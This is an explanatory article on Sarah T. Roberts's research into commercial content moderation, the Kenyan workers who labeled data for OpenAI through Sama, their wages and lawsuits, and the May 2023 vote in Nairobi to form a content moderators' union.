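# Sarah T. Roberts on Organizing by Content Moderators and AI Data Workers

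## Sarah T. Roberts and the outsourced work behind platforms and chatbots

Sarah T. Roberts, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), has studied content moderators, the people who screen social media posts for a living, since 2010. In March 2023 Roberts also discussed the Kenyans who labeled text for OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. On 1 May 2023 about 200 moderators from two outsourcing firms in Nairobi voted to form the African Content Moderators Union, the Kenyan newspaper Nation reported. Roberts has made no known statement about the union.

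According to UCLA, Roberts coined the term "commercial content moderation" at the start of this research. It means making sure that posts on large commercial platforms comply with the law, ethical norms and each site's own rules. Roberts studies the people paid to do this work rather than the volunteers who moderate many online forums. A dissertation followed in 2014 and then a book, *Behind the Screen*, for which Roberts (2019) interviewed workers from Silicon Valley to the Philippines. The 2022 paperback has a new preface. According to UCLA's *Sarah T. Roberts* page, Roberts is a professor of Information Studies, Gender Studies and Labor Studies, and spent part of 2022 as a staff researcher at Twitter. UCLA also credits Roberts with expert testimony in several lawsuits worldwide but doesn't name the cases.

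Journalists found this work before most scholars did. Around 2012, a Moroccan man told the reporter Adrian Chen that he earned $1 an hour screening Facebook content. In *A Look Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, Hendrix (2022) recalled that story and Roberts's dissertation when introducing a podcast episode about Facebook's moderators in Nairobi. The lowest-paid of those moderators then took home about $1.50 an hour.

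Roberts has been wary of generalizing about working conditions. In an interview about the book, Roberts told UCLA that a moderator in a company's Silicon Valley offices may have a very different experience from someone working at home through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people by the task. Many others work in something closer to a call center, where pay and support vary by company and country. Moderation work in Nairobi is of this kind, and what follows describes only that arrangement.

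### What a moderator does and what a labeler does

Perrigo (2022), in *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop*, an investigation for TIME magazine, followed the routine of a moderator at Sama, an outsourcing firm headquartered in California. Sama's Nairobi office had moderated Facebook for all of sub-Saharan Africa since 2019. The moderator, whom Perrigo calls Idris, logs into software that Facebook designed. Each time a post appears, a clock starts, and Idris checks the post against Facebook's rules and decides whether to remove it. A more senior employee, the quality analyst, reviews some of the same posts. If the two disagree, the analyst's decision stands and Idris's score falls. When both would remove a post, they must also agree on the reason.

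Sama expected moderators to make the correct call at least 84% of the time and to average about 50 seconds a post. Employees told Perrigo that the time target could drop to 36 seconds or rise to 70, depending on workload and staffing. At 50 seconds a post, a moderator would review nearly 580 posts in eight hours at the screen. A video counted as one post, whatever its length. Under Facebook's guidelines, moderators were to approve a video after 15 seconds if its title, transcript, thumbnail and top comments looked innocent and neither users nor Facebook's software had flagged a particular moment in it. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said that the rule let moderators use their judgment and avoid wasting time on long videos that showed no sign of a violation. Perrigo found long videos in which the incitement to violence came well after the opening, and suggested that the emphasis on speed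 might explain why they had stayed online.

Like a content moderator, a data labeler reads or watches material and categorizes it, but the labeler's job is to produce the label, not to remove anything. For abusive text, the labeler marks a passage as, say, hate speech or sexual violence, a quality analyst checks the mark, and the outsourcing firm delivers a batch of marked passages to its client. The client's engineers use the batch to train a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort new text. They can run the classifier on a chatbot's replies, to stop abusive ones from reaching the user, or on text they plan to use to train the next chatbot. Unlike a moderator's decision about a single post, the labeler's judgment helps train a program that will make similar decisions many times.

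The two jobs are still closely related. Facebook was training programs to detect hate speech before OpenAI borrowed the method, and one firm, Sama, employed people for both jobs. Gebrekidan (2024), who moderated Facebook from Nairobi as a Sama employee, counts moderators among data workers, the wider group of people who label, sort or check data for pay. Gebrekidan also objects to calling this work low-skill, saying that companies deliberately break it into small pieces and then insist that it is easy.

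### From client company to worker

In outsourced work, a client company such as Meta signs a service contract with an outsourcing firm such as Sama, which signs an employment contract with the worker. The client and the worker have no contract with each other, although the worker may spend the whole day in the client's software applying the client's rules. This is the usual arrangement in content moderation. Facebook told Perrigo that it used more than 15,000 moderators worldwide, and outsourcing firms employed most of them. Coda Story gives an estimate of 100,000 people working for firms that supply moderation to companies like Meta, Google and TikTok.

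Meta and its contractor Sama divide the work of moderating a Facebook post in Amharic, one of the languages of Ethiopia. Meta writes the rules, provides the screen on which the moderator sees the post, and sends staff from Dublin every few months to explain policy changes. Sama recruits the moderator, requires a nondisclosure agreement, schedules the shifts, measures speed and accuracy each week, and pays the wage. Sama received $3.9 million from Meta under their moderation contract in 2022, according to internal documents that TIME reviewed; both companies declined to comment on the figure. In early 2022, a Kenyan moderator took home about $1.46 an hour, and one from abroad took home about $2.20 because of a relocation bonus. Two weeks after Perrigo's investigation appeared, Sama announced a raise that brought the lowest wage to around $2.20 an hour (Perrigo, 2022, *Facebook Content Moderators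 in Kenya To Receive Pay Rise*).

It is harder to tell who sets the targets than who pays. Idris attributed the 50-second target to Sama's managers, and performance reviews that Perrigo saw confirm that Sama measured its moderators against it. But Idris also said the managers justified the pressure by telling moderators that the client had noticed their slow times. Meta said it asks its contractors to encourage moderators to take as much time as they need, and a Facebook vice president wrote in 2018 that reviewers had no quotas. Sama did not respond to questions about targets. Perrigo's account includes no document in which Meta asks for 50 seconds. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that Sama imposed the target and that its managers at least invoked Meta's expectations when they enforced it.

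The same division made it awkward for moderators to complain about their pay to the company paying for the work. Five moderators told Perrigo that before each visit from Facebook's staff, Sama's managers instructed them not to discuss their pay with the visitors. At least one employment contract forbade unauthorized contact with Facebook employees.

### Sama's labeling for OpenAI

The best-documented example of labeling in Nairobi is a small job that Sama did for OpenAI. GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, was trained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. Perrigo (2023) estimated in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a second investigation for TIME, that cleaning the source text by hand would have taken hundreds of people decades. A classifier could do the cleaning, but it first had to be trained on labeled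 examples.

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, for labeling written descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Beginning that November, it sent tens of thousands of passages to Kenya. Sama split around three dozen workers into three teams, one for each subject. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and some described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in detail. Labelers referred difficult cases to OpenAI's researchers. In March 2022 one asked how to mark a story about a rape in which the victim's consent later became ambiguous. The document that Perrigo saw contains no reply.

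Under the contracts, OpenAI was to pay Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, while the labelers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Most were "agents", the junior grade, who earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month plus a bonus of around $70 for working with explicit material. With commission for speed and accuracy, an agent who beat every target earned $1.44 an hour after tax. Quality analysts who met all their targets earned $2 an hour. Kenya has no single minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour.

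Three employees said Sama expected them to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. At that pace, a labeler had two to four minutes for each passage and, at $1.32 an hour, earned about five to eight cents for it.

Sama disputed these numbers, putting the requirement at 70 passages a shift and the pay at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, though its spokesperson would not say which jobs paid near the top of that range. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers had contributed to a tool it later built into ChatGPT. It said that it had issued no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health provision. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and could see a counselor individually. All four employees Perrigo interviewed said that the work had scarred them mentally and that counseling sessions were rare and unhelpful.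 Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time for individual and group sessions. The wage figures are better supported than the workload figures, because Perrigo had payslips and internal documents as well as interviews, whereas the evidence on workload is the conflicting accounts of three anonymous employees and Sama.

Sama's hourly profit was less than the gap between $12.50 and $2. The wage figures are after tax, so an hour of labeling cost Sama more than the labeler received. Sama said that the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of the quality analysts and team leaders who worked on the project. It gave no breakdown, so nobody outside the firm can calculate its margin. The labeler's take-home share of the price was between 11% and 16% by Perrigo's numbers and between 12% and 30% by Sama's. On these figures, OpenAI could have covered a doubling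 of the lowest take-home wage by paying about 11% more per hour, plus tax.

Sama's work for OpenAI ended early. In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting violent and sexual images, and delivered a sample of 1,400. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the work began, and that it stopped the pilot and gave notice on all its other OpenAI work as soon as its East African staff raised concerns. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication and said that it had never wanted such images and had not opened them. Four Sama employees remembered their managers giving a different reason, the bad publicity from TIME's article about Facebook's moderators, published that month. The two explanations could both be true. Three days after the article, Sama's chief executive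 told senior colleagues that the firm would wind down its work for OpenAI.

Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months earlier than planned, and OpenAI later valued the work at about $150,000. Most of the labelers moved to projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One labeler recalled that when managers explained that the firm wanted to spare its staff such material, the workers answered that "it was a way to provide for our families."

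### Which firm worked for whom

The companies have confirmed Sama's links to both of its clients. Criddle and Murgia (2023), in *Meta closes east African content moderation hub run by Sama*, reported for the Financial Times that Meta first hired the firm in 2017 to label data and help train its AI, and that the Nairobi office was moderating content within two years. In January 2023 Sama announced that from March it would stop moderating content and labeling text, and would concentrate on labeling images and video for computer vision. Meta remained a client for other work until 2026, when its departure led Sama to lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). TIME (2026) reported in November that Sama is now liquidating.

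Majorel, a Luxembourg firm, moderated TikTok from Nairobi. One of its employees there described the work to a reporter for WIRED's *Meta Lurches Toward Another Moderation Crisis* in January 2023, and Perrigo (2023), in *Former TikTok Moderator Threatens Lawsuit in Kenya*, named another, James Oyange Odhiambo. Foxglove, a London legal charity that supports moderators, said in January 2023, citing workers, that Majorel would also take over Sama's moderation for Meta. This was unconfirmed at first, and Meta did not answer when TIME asked about it.

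By April, TechCabal's *Meta to cut ties with its content moderators in Kenya* (2023) was describing Majorel as Sama's replacement, but a Kenyan court had barred Majorel in March from proceeding with the contract. In October, Majorel gave about 200 of its 1,200 employees notice of possible redundancy. It blamed the court order without naming the client, which sources in TechCabal's *Majorel will lay off 200 employees* identified as Meta.

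## What Roberts argues about the work and about organizing

On 21 March 2023, six weeks before the Nairobi vote, the American business-news program Marketplace published *The human labor behind AI chatbots and other smart tools*, an interview with Roberts about the people who label data for AI. Roberts recommended Perrigo's article on the Kenyan labelers and said that labeling is a kind of content moderation and that AI is adding to the number of people who do such work. Roberts added that technology companies could have organized the work differently, and that by hiding it they also hide the limits of their tools. The interview did not cover unions, which Roberts discussed most directly in a 2019 talk, so a reader has to assemble the argument about organizing from statements made several years apart.

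### Labeling as moderation

Roberts told Marketplace, "I think of data labelling frankly as content moderation before the fact," and said this was true of both the practice and the material conditions. People in both jobs spend their days going through the worst content on the internet, usually for an outsourcing firm and at low wages.

Roberts had held this view since before ChatGPT existed. In the 2019 Council on Foreign Relations talk *Behind the Screen*, Roberts said that one person may have a job in "community management" and another in preparing data for machine learning, while both do some form of commercial content moderation. In *Episode 12* of The Tech Humanist Show, streamed on 1 October 2020, Roberts described watching companies advertise for people to classify datasets, "which is just moderation before the fact." Perrigo's article gave Roberts a case that closely fitted this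 view, because Sama employed people for both content moderation and data classification.

Roberts's comparison holds for people who label abusive material for an outsourcing firm, but it fits other labeling less well. Marketplace followed the interview with the example of a Chinese center where workers marked bicycles, pedestrians and strollers in street scenes for a self-driving car project. One of them earned about $11,000 a year plus commission, twice the average salary in the province. Later in 2023 Marketplace interviewed someone who had tried this kind of work and found it boring and repetitive, though some people enjoyed better jobs such as teaching poetry to an AI. A worker who labels bicycles may share a moderator's worries about pay and job security but not the trauma.

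### Does AI remove the work?

Roberts told Marketplace that the number of people doing work such as content moderation was growing "at an exponential pace." This was "just the opposite" of what people in the industry had said for years, which was that concern for moderators was appropriate but would soon be out of date because AI would do the job.

Roberts has described two ways automation creates work. In the 2019 talk, Roberts gave the example of software that searches for forbidden posts and finds so many possible violations that the company needs more people to check them. In 2020, Roberts called the people who sort data for training machine learning systems "a whole new stratum" of workers.

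In *Behind the Screen*, a dissertation that shares its title with the later book, Roberts (2014) expected moderation to require people until computing power and computer vision made "exponential strides." Even then, Roberts thought, companies would probably prefer human labor because they could keep finding cheaper places to hire. The same year, Roberts told Western University, where Roberts then taught, that the job depended on taste, context and cultural familiarity, "things you can't program." AI has since made the kind of strides Roberts described, so the limits of machines are now a poor reason to expect these jobs to last. The cost argument holds up better, but only while a worker in Manila or Nairobi costs less than the software.

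Roberts was also less emphatic in 2019 than in 2023. Catherine Powell, who hosted the 2019 talk, wrote about it that December with Abigail Van Buren in *Invisible Workers on the Global Assembly Line*. According to them, Roberts thought that human oversight was unlikely to disappear soon but might decrease.

The claim of "exponential" growth comes without a count of workers. Marketplace added an estimate by Grand View Research, a market research firm, that data collection and labeling was worth over $2.2 billion in 2022, but one year's revenue doesn't show how many people did the work or whether their number was rising. In 2019, Roberts roughly estimated that there were 100,000 moderators, extrapolating from what Google and Facebook had published about their own workforces.

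The clearest recent challenge to the claim comes from Berlin, where TikTok employed around 400 people in 2025. About 150 of them moderated videos in German and other languages in its Trust and Safety department. Management announced plans to dissolve the department, replacing most of the staff with AI and outsourcing the rest of the work. The moderators went on strike with Ver.di, Germany's service-sector union. They demanded a year's notice and three years' salary in severance, but management refused to negotiate. This account comes from ZNetwork, a commentary site firmly on the strikers' side. Its article is careless with dates and gives 23 July 2025 as the start of the strike, but also 23 September as the start of a four-day strike.

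The Berlin case contradicts Roberts on moderators employed directly by a platform. Management gave AI as its reason for cutting their jobs, and ZNetwork calls this the first mass dismissal in Germany explicitly justified this way. The dismissals don't show that the software does the job as well as the moderators did. Hannah, a moderator on strike, said that AI could not recognize a video glorifying eating disorders because it "doesn't understand context," but she had a job at stake and ZNetwork reports no test of her claim.

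The case is less clear for the workforce as a whole. Part of the moderation was to go to contractors. ZNetwork adds that the algorithms need constant retraining, which management planned to give to lower-paid workers or outside firms. If so, TikTok was cutting moderation jobs in Berlin while creating some moderation and labeling jobs elsewhere, and nobody has published the numbers needed to tell which change was larger. The strikers' slogan, "We trained your machines," suggests that they had been moderating and labeling at the same time, since their decisions about videos had served as training data.

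Labeling jobs are not safe either. Sama laid off workers in 2026, three years after it gave up content moderation. But neither its loss of one contract nor its earlier hiring shows whether the world needs more or fewer labelers. Roberts was right that automation creates work for people. The claim that it creates more work than it destroys remains unproven, and even if that were true, it would have done little for the Berlin moderators.

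### Conditions as a choice

Roberts told Marketplace that the companies behind AI tools "could have really chosen any model" for setting up the work and treating the workers. In Roberts's view, the one they picked "says something about tech companies."

The 2019 talk contains better evidence for this than the interview does. Companies told Roberts that moderation was "mission critical," yet they treated it as a cost to keep down. Moderators in the Philippines said they once had about thirty seconds for each item and now had ten to twelve. Roberts compared this to halving their wage, but the cut in pay per item was larger. At an unchanged hourly wage, a moderator who has to review two and a half to three times as many items earns 60% to 67% less for each.

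Moderators also had ideas for improving the job, most of them cheap. Above all, they wanted higher pay. Some wanted therapy sessions to be compulsory, because under the voluntary system a moderator had to walk past the boss and coworkers to reach the therapist's room, so everyone could see who was struggling. Others wanted to be able to skip a category of material on a bad day, or to watch videos without sound. Some already squinted to blur the gore, and Roberts pointed out that software could blur it for them.

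After a run of bad publicity, Facebook announced in May 2019 that moderators at outside firms in the United States would earn at least $15 an hour, with more in expensive cities. This showed that Facebook could change conditions at its contractors when it wanted to. Roberts told UCLA that the announcement was heartening, but noted that Facebook had not yet extended the minimum to other countries. Google promised to reach the same level by 2022, and Roberts heard only "deafening silence" from the rest of the industry. Sama also raised pay in Nairobi after TIME's investigation, though on a much smaller scale. Pressure worked in both cases, but each improvement was limited to one country or one firm.

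Powell and Van Buren report, however, that Roberts regarded some of the harshness as inherent in the work. One example in the dissertation is a moderator at an American news site whom Roberts calls Melinda Green. Green worked from home for an hourly wage that she considered good. She still cried often, checked the site during classes and outside her paid hours, and called herself a "sin eater," after the poor villagers in England and Wales who ate bread passed over a corpse to take on the dead person's sins. A better employer could not have made abusive remarks harmless, though it could have given Green more power over the users who wrote them. She felt those users could always take their remarks elsewhere.

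"Any model" also fits some companies better than others. OpenAI or Meta can decide to pay more for the work, but an outsourcing firm that raises its price may lose the contract to a cheaper competitor. Roberts described this kind of competition between sites, which Powell and Van Buren call a "race to the bottom."

### What hiding the workers conceals

Roberts also told Marketplace that when companies erase the people behind a tool, its users cannot appreciate the labor that went into it or "the limits of the tools and how they should be applied." Roberts gave the example of a request to ChatGPT for an annotated bibliography in Roberts's own field. The first of about ten entries was a real book by a colleague, but most of the others were made up, with real journal titles and page numbers.

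This is a weak illustration, because the false references have no connection to the hiding of labelers and ChatGPT in early 2023 is a poor guide to what such systems do now. Sama's work for OpenAI is a better one. When a labeler asked OpenAI how to mark the story in which consent was ambiguous, somebody had to decide, and the answer would help determine what the filter blocked. A user who sees only the filter can't know that a judgment was needed, or who made it.

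Workers do not necessarily gain much from being visible. In 2014 Roberts briefly hoped that Whisper, an app for anonymous confessions, might help its moderators earn some respect, because it advertised them as curators who picked out the best posts. Then the reporter Adrian Chen visited the moderators and found contractors in a Philippine call center. Apart from choosing posts to feature, they did essentially the same work as the moderators in Roberts's study.

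### What Roberts has said about unions

In the 2019 talk, Roberts listed the pressures that might make companies treat moderators better: regulation ("the big one"), lawsuits, bad press, unhappy consumers, academic research and labor organizing. Roberts said companies see organizing as "a huge threat" that they are "trying to avoid at all costs." Roberts considered it obvious that they put moderation where organized labor is probably weak, such as in the Philippines.

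Powell and Van Buren attribute to Roberts the stronger claim that technology companies intentionally made the job alienating to prevent organizing and whistle-blowing. They are paraphrasing her, and they quote no company document in support. The features of the job that Roberts describes would make organizing difficult whatever the companies intended. Moderators sign nondisclosure agreements and seldom stay long. They work under different job titles, in different industries, and may not recognize one another as colleagues. Even in a Silicon Valley office, contractors wear badges of a different color from the engineers'.

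Most of the seven moderators Roberts interviewed for the dissertation, all in Western countries, had a low opinion of moderation in India or the Philippines. Employers have made use of such attitudes. An Iowa firm advertised itself with the slogan "Outsource to Iowa, not India." Jacobin's *The Internet's Invisible Cleanup Crew*, a 2019 review of Roberts's book in the American socialist magazine, says the book describes "a global class of workers" who share insecure jobs, falling wages and rising quotas. Moderators may well share these conditions, but the low opinion some have of moderation in other countries is a reason they might not act together.

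Roberts's description of the Philippines is accurate. More than a million people there worked in call centers in 2022, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Filipino labor activist shares the dangers of trying to unionize call center* (2022), but their main advocate in that report, the BPO Industry Employees Network, was an association without bargaining power. The network is still looking for an effective way to organize these workers. LIRNEasia's *Pathways to Collective Power* describes a grant for it to test methods between November 2025 and April 2027.

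Avoiding unions may have been one reason companies went to the Philippines, but Roberts's talk does not establish how much it mattered. The country also offered low wages and many workers who speak American English, a legacy of colonial rule that Roberts also mentions. She gives a different reason for moderation centers in Germany, where companies needed people who could respond quickly to German law.

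Roberts also argued in 2019 that software appeals to companies partly because they no longer have to worry about workers who resist, make their own choices or talk to the press. In 2020, Roberts asked how you get an algorithm "to call a journalist". Most of Roberts's research depended on moderators who were willing to break their nondisclosure agreements.

Roberts clearly sympathizes with labor organizing. The dissertation's dedication honors a grandfather who worked in the same factory for 45 years and "fought to organize labor there." But no comment by Roberts on the Nairobi union has been found, from before or after the vote. The closest evidence is an open letter released on 21 July 2022 by People vs. Big Tech, a coalition of campaign groups. *Stop Facebook from Silencing Whistleblower Daniel Motaung* urges Sama and Meta to support the unionization of their moderators. Motaung, a former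 Sama moderator, was suing both companies. UCLA's Center for Critical Internet Inquiry signed the letter, and UCLA names Roberts as the center's co-founder and faculty director. Roberts did not sign individually, so the letter is evidence of the center's position and only indirectly of Roberts's own. TIME reported that Sama said in reply that it supported unionization.

### What the argument implies for organizing

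Roberts has not turned these claims into a strategy for unions, so what follows is inference. If companies choose the conditions, workers can hope to change them by pressuring whichever company makes the choice. The client company largely determines pay and staffing because it decides what to spend, but the workers' contract is with the outsourcing firm. *The People Behind the Screens*, a report by the international service-union federation UNI Global Union, argues that the industry's structure serves to distance technology companies from responsibility. Facebook relied on that distance when it argued that it should not be a defendant in Motaung's case because it had never employed him. If a union wins a raise from the outsourcing firm, the client may take its business elsewhere.

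How easily a client can do this depends on the work. Moderation requires people who know particular languages, though they can sometimes be recruited from elsewhere, as when Sama brought moderators to Nairobi from other African countries. Labeling street scenes requires no particular language, so those workers should be easier to replace. A larger workforce would give a union more potential members, but it would also give the client more people to choose from. A strike by moderators may also hurt the company less if their past decisions have trained a program. About 70% of TikTok's Berlin workers belonged to the union, according to ZNetwork, yet they could not get management to negotiate, even in a country with strong labor law.

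Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Timnit Gebru dealt with this problem more directly in "The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence," an October 2022 essay in the magazine Noema. They share much of Roberts's diagnosis, including that talk of intelligent machines obscures the people who do the work. But they argued that support for organizing across national borders should be at the center of AI ethics, whereas Roberts put organizing last in a list that began with regulation and expected the strongest pressure to come from Europe. They also wanted highly paid technology employees to stand with the labelers, moderators and delivery drivers below them. Organizing across borders counters the threat of relocation in a way that a union in one city cannot, because a client gains less by moving work to people who will make the same demands.

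Moderators have started to build such an organization. The Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators announced its formation in Nairobi on 30 April 2025, according to *Global alliance of content moderators forms to fight exploitative working conditions* (Weatherbed, 2025). After the Berlin strike, Ver.di heard from unions around the world, and TikTok workers in London who faced similar cuts began to organize. To protect moderators like those in Berlin, an alliance would need members at the contractors that might take over their work. TikTok already used one such contractor, Teleperformance, in Kenya, where moderators earn €2 an hour, according to ZNetwork.

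## How the Nairobi workers organized, 2019 to 2023

The first attempt to organize content moderators in Nairobi collapsed in 2019, when Sama dismissed its leader. Two lawsuits followed, and some of the people who brought them went on to organize the second attempt, which led to a vote to form a union on 1 May 2023.

### The Alliance and the first lawsuit

In 2019 Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, started a group called the Alliance to negotiate over pay and mental health care. More than 100 colleagues took part, according to a Foxglove press release carried by Africa Solutions Media Hub (2023). They threatened to strike. Sama fired Motaung, accused him of putting its relationship with Facebook at risk, and told the others they were expendable, according to Nation's *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union*. The others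 then backed down. Sama has since maintained in court that the dismissal was lawful.

TIME's investigation of Sama made Motaung's story public in February 2022, and that May he sued Sama and Meta in Nairobi's labor court. According to a later appeal ruling, Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & another v Motaung & another* (2023), he sought 16 remedies, including a declaration that the companies had violated his constitutional rights and those of all current and former Facebook moderators hired through Sama. He alleged forced labor, human trafficking and union-busting, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Daniel Motaung*. He also wanted outsourced moderators to have the right to unionize and the same pay and health care as Meta's own employees.

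Motaung sued on behalf of his former colleagues as well as himself, so the case covered the whole workforce and not only his dismissal. Sama objected that he could not sue for people he had not named, and that he had no standing because he was a foreigner living outside Kenya. Foxglove says that losing the job had forced him to leave the country. If so, Sama was relying on a consequence of its own decision. Meta replied that it was not Motaung's employer and that the court had no power over a foreign company.

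In June 2022 lawyers for Meta and Sama asked the judge to stop Motaung from speaking to the press, arguing that he might prejudice the case. The judge declined but left open the possibility of contempt proceedings. On 26 July, five days after the open letter that UCLA's center signed, the companies told TIME that they would not pursue the matter.

### Sama's exit and the second lawsuit

In January 2023, Sama announced that it would leave content moderation and cut the jobs of its 260 Facebook moderators. On 20 March, 43 of them sued Meta, Sama and Majorel. They alleged that the cuts were retaliation for Motaung's lawsuit, according to Kenya Law's *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), a ruling from that April. They said Meta and Sama had come to see anyone hired through Sama as a threat because these moderators now knew their rights. They alleged that Sama therefore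 staged a "sham redundancy" and that Meta engaged Majorel on condition that it hire none of them.

Redundancy means that an employer no longer needs the work. Sama no longer needed moderators for African languages because it had given up the business, but Facebook still did. The claim that the redundancies were a sham is therefore much stronger if Meta was the real employer, as the moderators argued. They said that Meta controlled their daily work, including by setting their performance measures and recording their time and movements. They called Sama and Majorel "mere conduits" that shielded Meta from liability. Meta answered that it was neither present nor trading in Kenya.

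The timing of the cuts fits retaliation, but it also fits a firm that wanted to escape bad publicity. Sama stopped labeling text at the same time, although neither lawsuit concerned that work. The alleged condition on Majorel, if proven, would be harder to explain innocently. According to The Star's *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023), Sama has said that it always followed Kenyan law and provided mental health services, while Majorel does not comment on litigation. The labor court has not settled the question. It postponed rulings in both cases in February 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026) still described an open dispute that November.

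The lawsuit began with 43 plaintiffs. On 13 April the court let more moderators join, and its ruling a week later lists 183 plaintiffs, with one name appearing twice. Nation counted 184 and Foxglove later counted 185. The lawsuit united the plaintiffs around a common complaint just as the union drive was starting. Kauna Malgwi, a Nigerian who was one of the original 43, spoke publicly for the union on the day of the vote. Sonia Kgomo, another plaintiff, later said she was one of the people trying to form the union.

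### How labelers and TikTok moderators joined

Before joining the union, Richard Mathenge led a team of labelers on Sama's work for OpenAI. Hendrix (2023) interviewed him, Kgomo and a former TikTok moderator in December 2023 for *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa*. Mathenge said that Sama had promised the labelers counseling when it hired them, and that at first they felt lucky to have work during the pandemic. By the second week they seemed withdrawn and disturbed. He messaged them late at night to ask what they had read, and eventually began reading the material himself. He asked management for help, then went to a director's office and warned that the team would take matters into its own hands. He said managers considered this arrogant, and Sama ended his contract.

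Mathenge, like Motaung, lost his job at Sama after pressing for better mental health care. Labelers and moderators at the firm both had low pay and worked with disturbing material, much as Roberts's comparison of the two jobs would suggest. Some people had done both jobs. In the 2024 documentary *Data Workers Organizing*, Mathenge presents three former colleagues with experience of labeling and moderation. But at the May meeting he said that labelers had been "treated as different and less than moderators". He wanted the union to be an umbrella for technology workers across Africa, which would give both groups the same standing.

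James Oyange Odhiambo, usually known as James Oyange, had spent nine months moderating TikTok for a different employer, Majorel. His contract gave his job title as customer service representative. In April 2023 Majorel told him it would not renew the contract. He told Coda Story he believed managers had blacklisted him for speaking up about pay and conditions. A few weeks later an old colleague put him in touch with Foxglove. At a meeting, he was stunned to find that moderators for other companies had the same problems. "This is not a Mojez issue," he concluded, using his nickname, and he devoted himself to the union drive.

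### The meeting of 1 May 2023

The workers met on Labour Day at the Mövenpick Hotel in Nairobi. TIME reported that more than 150 people attended, as did Foxglove and Musau (2023) in *Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT content moderators in Kenya finally unionise*. Nation reported 200, as did Mwanaspoti's *Kenyan Facebook content moderators form union* (2023), but the two papers have the same parent company. The group's television station, NTV Kenya, gave 150 in *Kenya-based Facebook, TikTok, ChatGPT content moderators resolve to form union*, in wording close to Nation's. The figures may not conflict, since 200 is more than 150, but none of these outlets explains how anyone counted the attendees.

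Those present were current and former employees of outsourcing firms who together moderated in 14 African languages. They had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT. Nation and Foxglove also list YouTube, but TIME does not. Motaung traveled from South Africa to speak. When the organizers announced that the vote had passed, confetti fell and moderators danced on the stage to music from their home countries.

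The participants wanted higher pay, proper mental health care and more secure jobs. Motaung told Nation that moderators did hazardous work without hazard pay and that strict nondisclosure agreements left some of them feeling silenced. Mercy Mutemi, a lawyer for the moderators, promised to help them register the union and bargain.

Foxglove and Superrr Lab, a German nonprofit, paid for the event. Earlier that year the two had held a similar summit in Germany with Ver.di, the union that later led the Berlin strike, according to Foxglove's *Looking back at the Nairobi content moderation summit*. TIME reports that Foxglove gets some of its money from the Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundation. The workers' grievances were still their own, but because outside groups paid for the event, its turnout is poor evidence of whether the workers could finance a union themselves.

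Kenya's established labor movement was sympathetic too. Francis Atwoli, who leads the Central Organization of Trade Unions, said in a Labour Day speech that outsourcing facilitated modern-day slavery. Nation mentions no offer of practical help from Atwoli's organization, although the organization was already an interested party in the moderators' March lawsuit.

### What the vote did

The participants voted to form and register a union. The vote did not oblige Sama, Majorel or any client company to negotiate with them. Foxglove called it the "first formal step" toward a union.

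Kenya's *Labour Relations Act* (2007) sets out how to register a union. Two promoters apply to the Registrar of Trade Unions for a certificate, without which nobody may recruit members for a new union. The Registrar has 30 days to issue it, unless the application is defective or the name is too close to that of an existing union. The promoters then have six months to apply for registration. They need a constitution, an office in Kenya, the signatures of seven members and the minutes of a meeting at which at least 50 members decided to register. Both attendance figures for the Nairobi meeting are well above 50, so it would have met that requirement if enough of those present qualified as members.

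The Registrar then advertises the application, so that existing unions can object, and consults the National Labour Board. If the Registrar refuses, the applicants are entitled to reasons and can appeal to the labor court. Once registered, the union is a legal body that can sue and sign contracts.

Even a registered union would need a recognition agreement, in which an employer accepts the union as its employees' representative, and a collective agreement, in which the two sides settle pay and other conditions in writing. The Nairobi union had neither when its members celebrated at the Mövenpick, and no report since then describes either.

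### The attempt to register

The union had about 400 members by October 2023, its organizers told Context (*Mental trauma*, 2023). But it had not yet registered, and Motaung complained that the process was long. Sama told Context that it had "applauded the news" of the union's formation and would happily engage with any such group. Sama no longer employed content moderators by then, so this committed it to little. Meta said that it required its contractors to provide industry-leading pay, benefits and support, and that it encouraged reviewers to raise problems.

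Coda Story also reported that month that the union was unregistered. Roberts had told the publication in an interview, "The only hope is for workers to push back." According to Coda Story, Roberts believes that collective bargaining is the only way to change working conditions, and devoted the end of *Behind the Screen* to the promise of organized labor. The quoted remarks don't mention the Nairobi union, but they appeared in an article largely about it. They also give organizing much more weight than the 2019 talk did.

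About a year after the vote, Oyange told Nonprofit Quarterly that the organizers had drafted a constitution and submitted their "promoter certificate" but had heard nothing from the ministry. It is unclear which stage of the process they had reached. If they were still waiting for the certificate that allows recruitment, the Registrar may have missed the 30-day deadline. If they already had it and had applied for registration, the law set no deadline for the decision.

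Oyange blamed an alliance of technology companies, outsourcing firms and the Kenyan government. He said the government regarded the companies as investors and the union as a threat to jobs. His evidence was that outsourcing managers had begun posting pictures of themselves with cabinet secretaries and proposing new developments. This suggests that the firms were seeking political favor, but it does not show that anyone asked the ministry to hold up the application.

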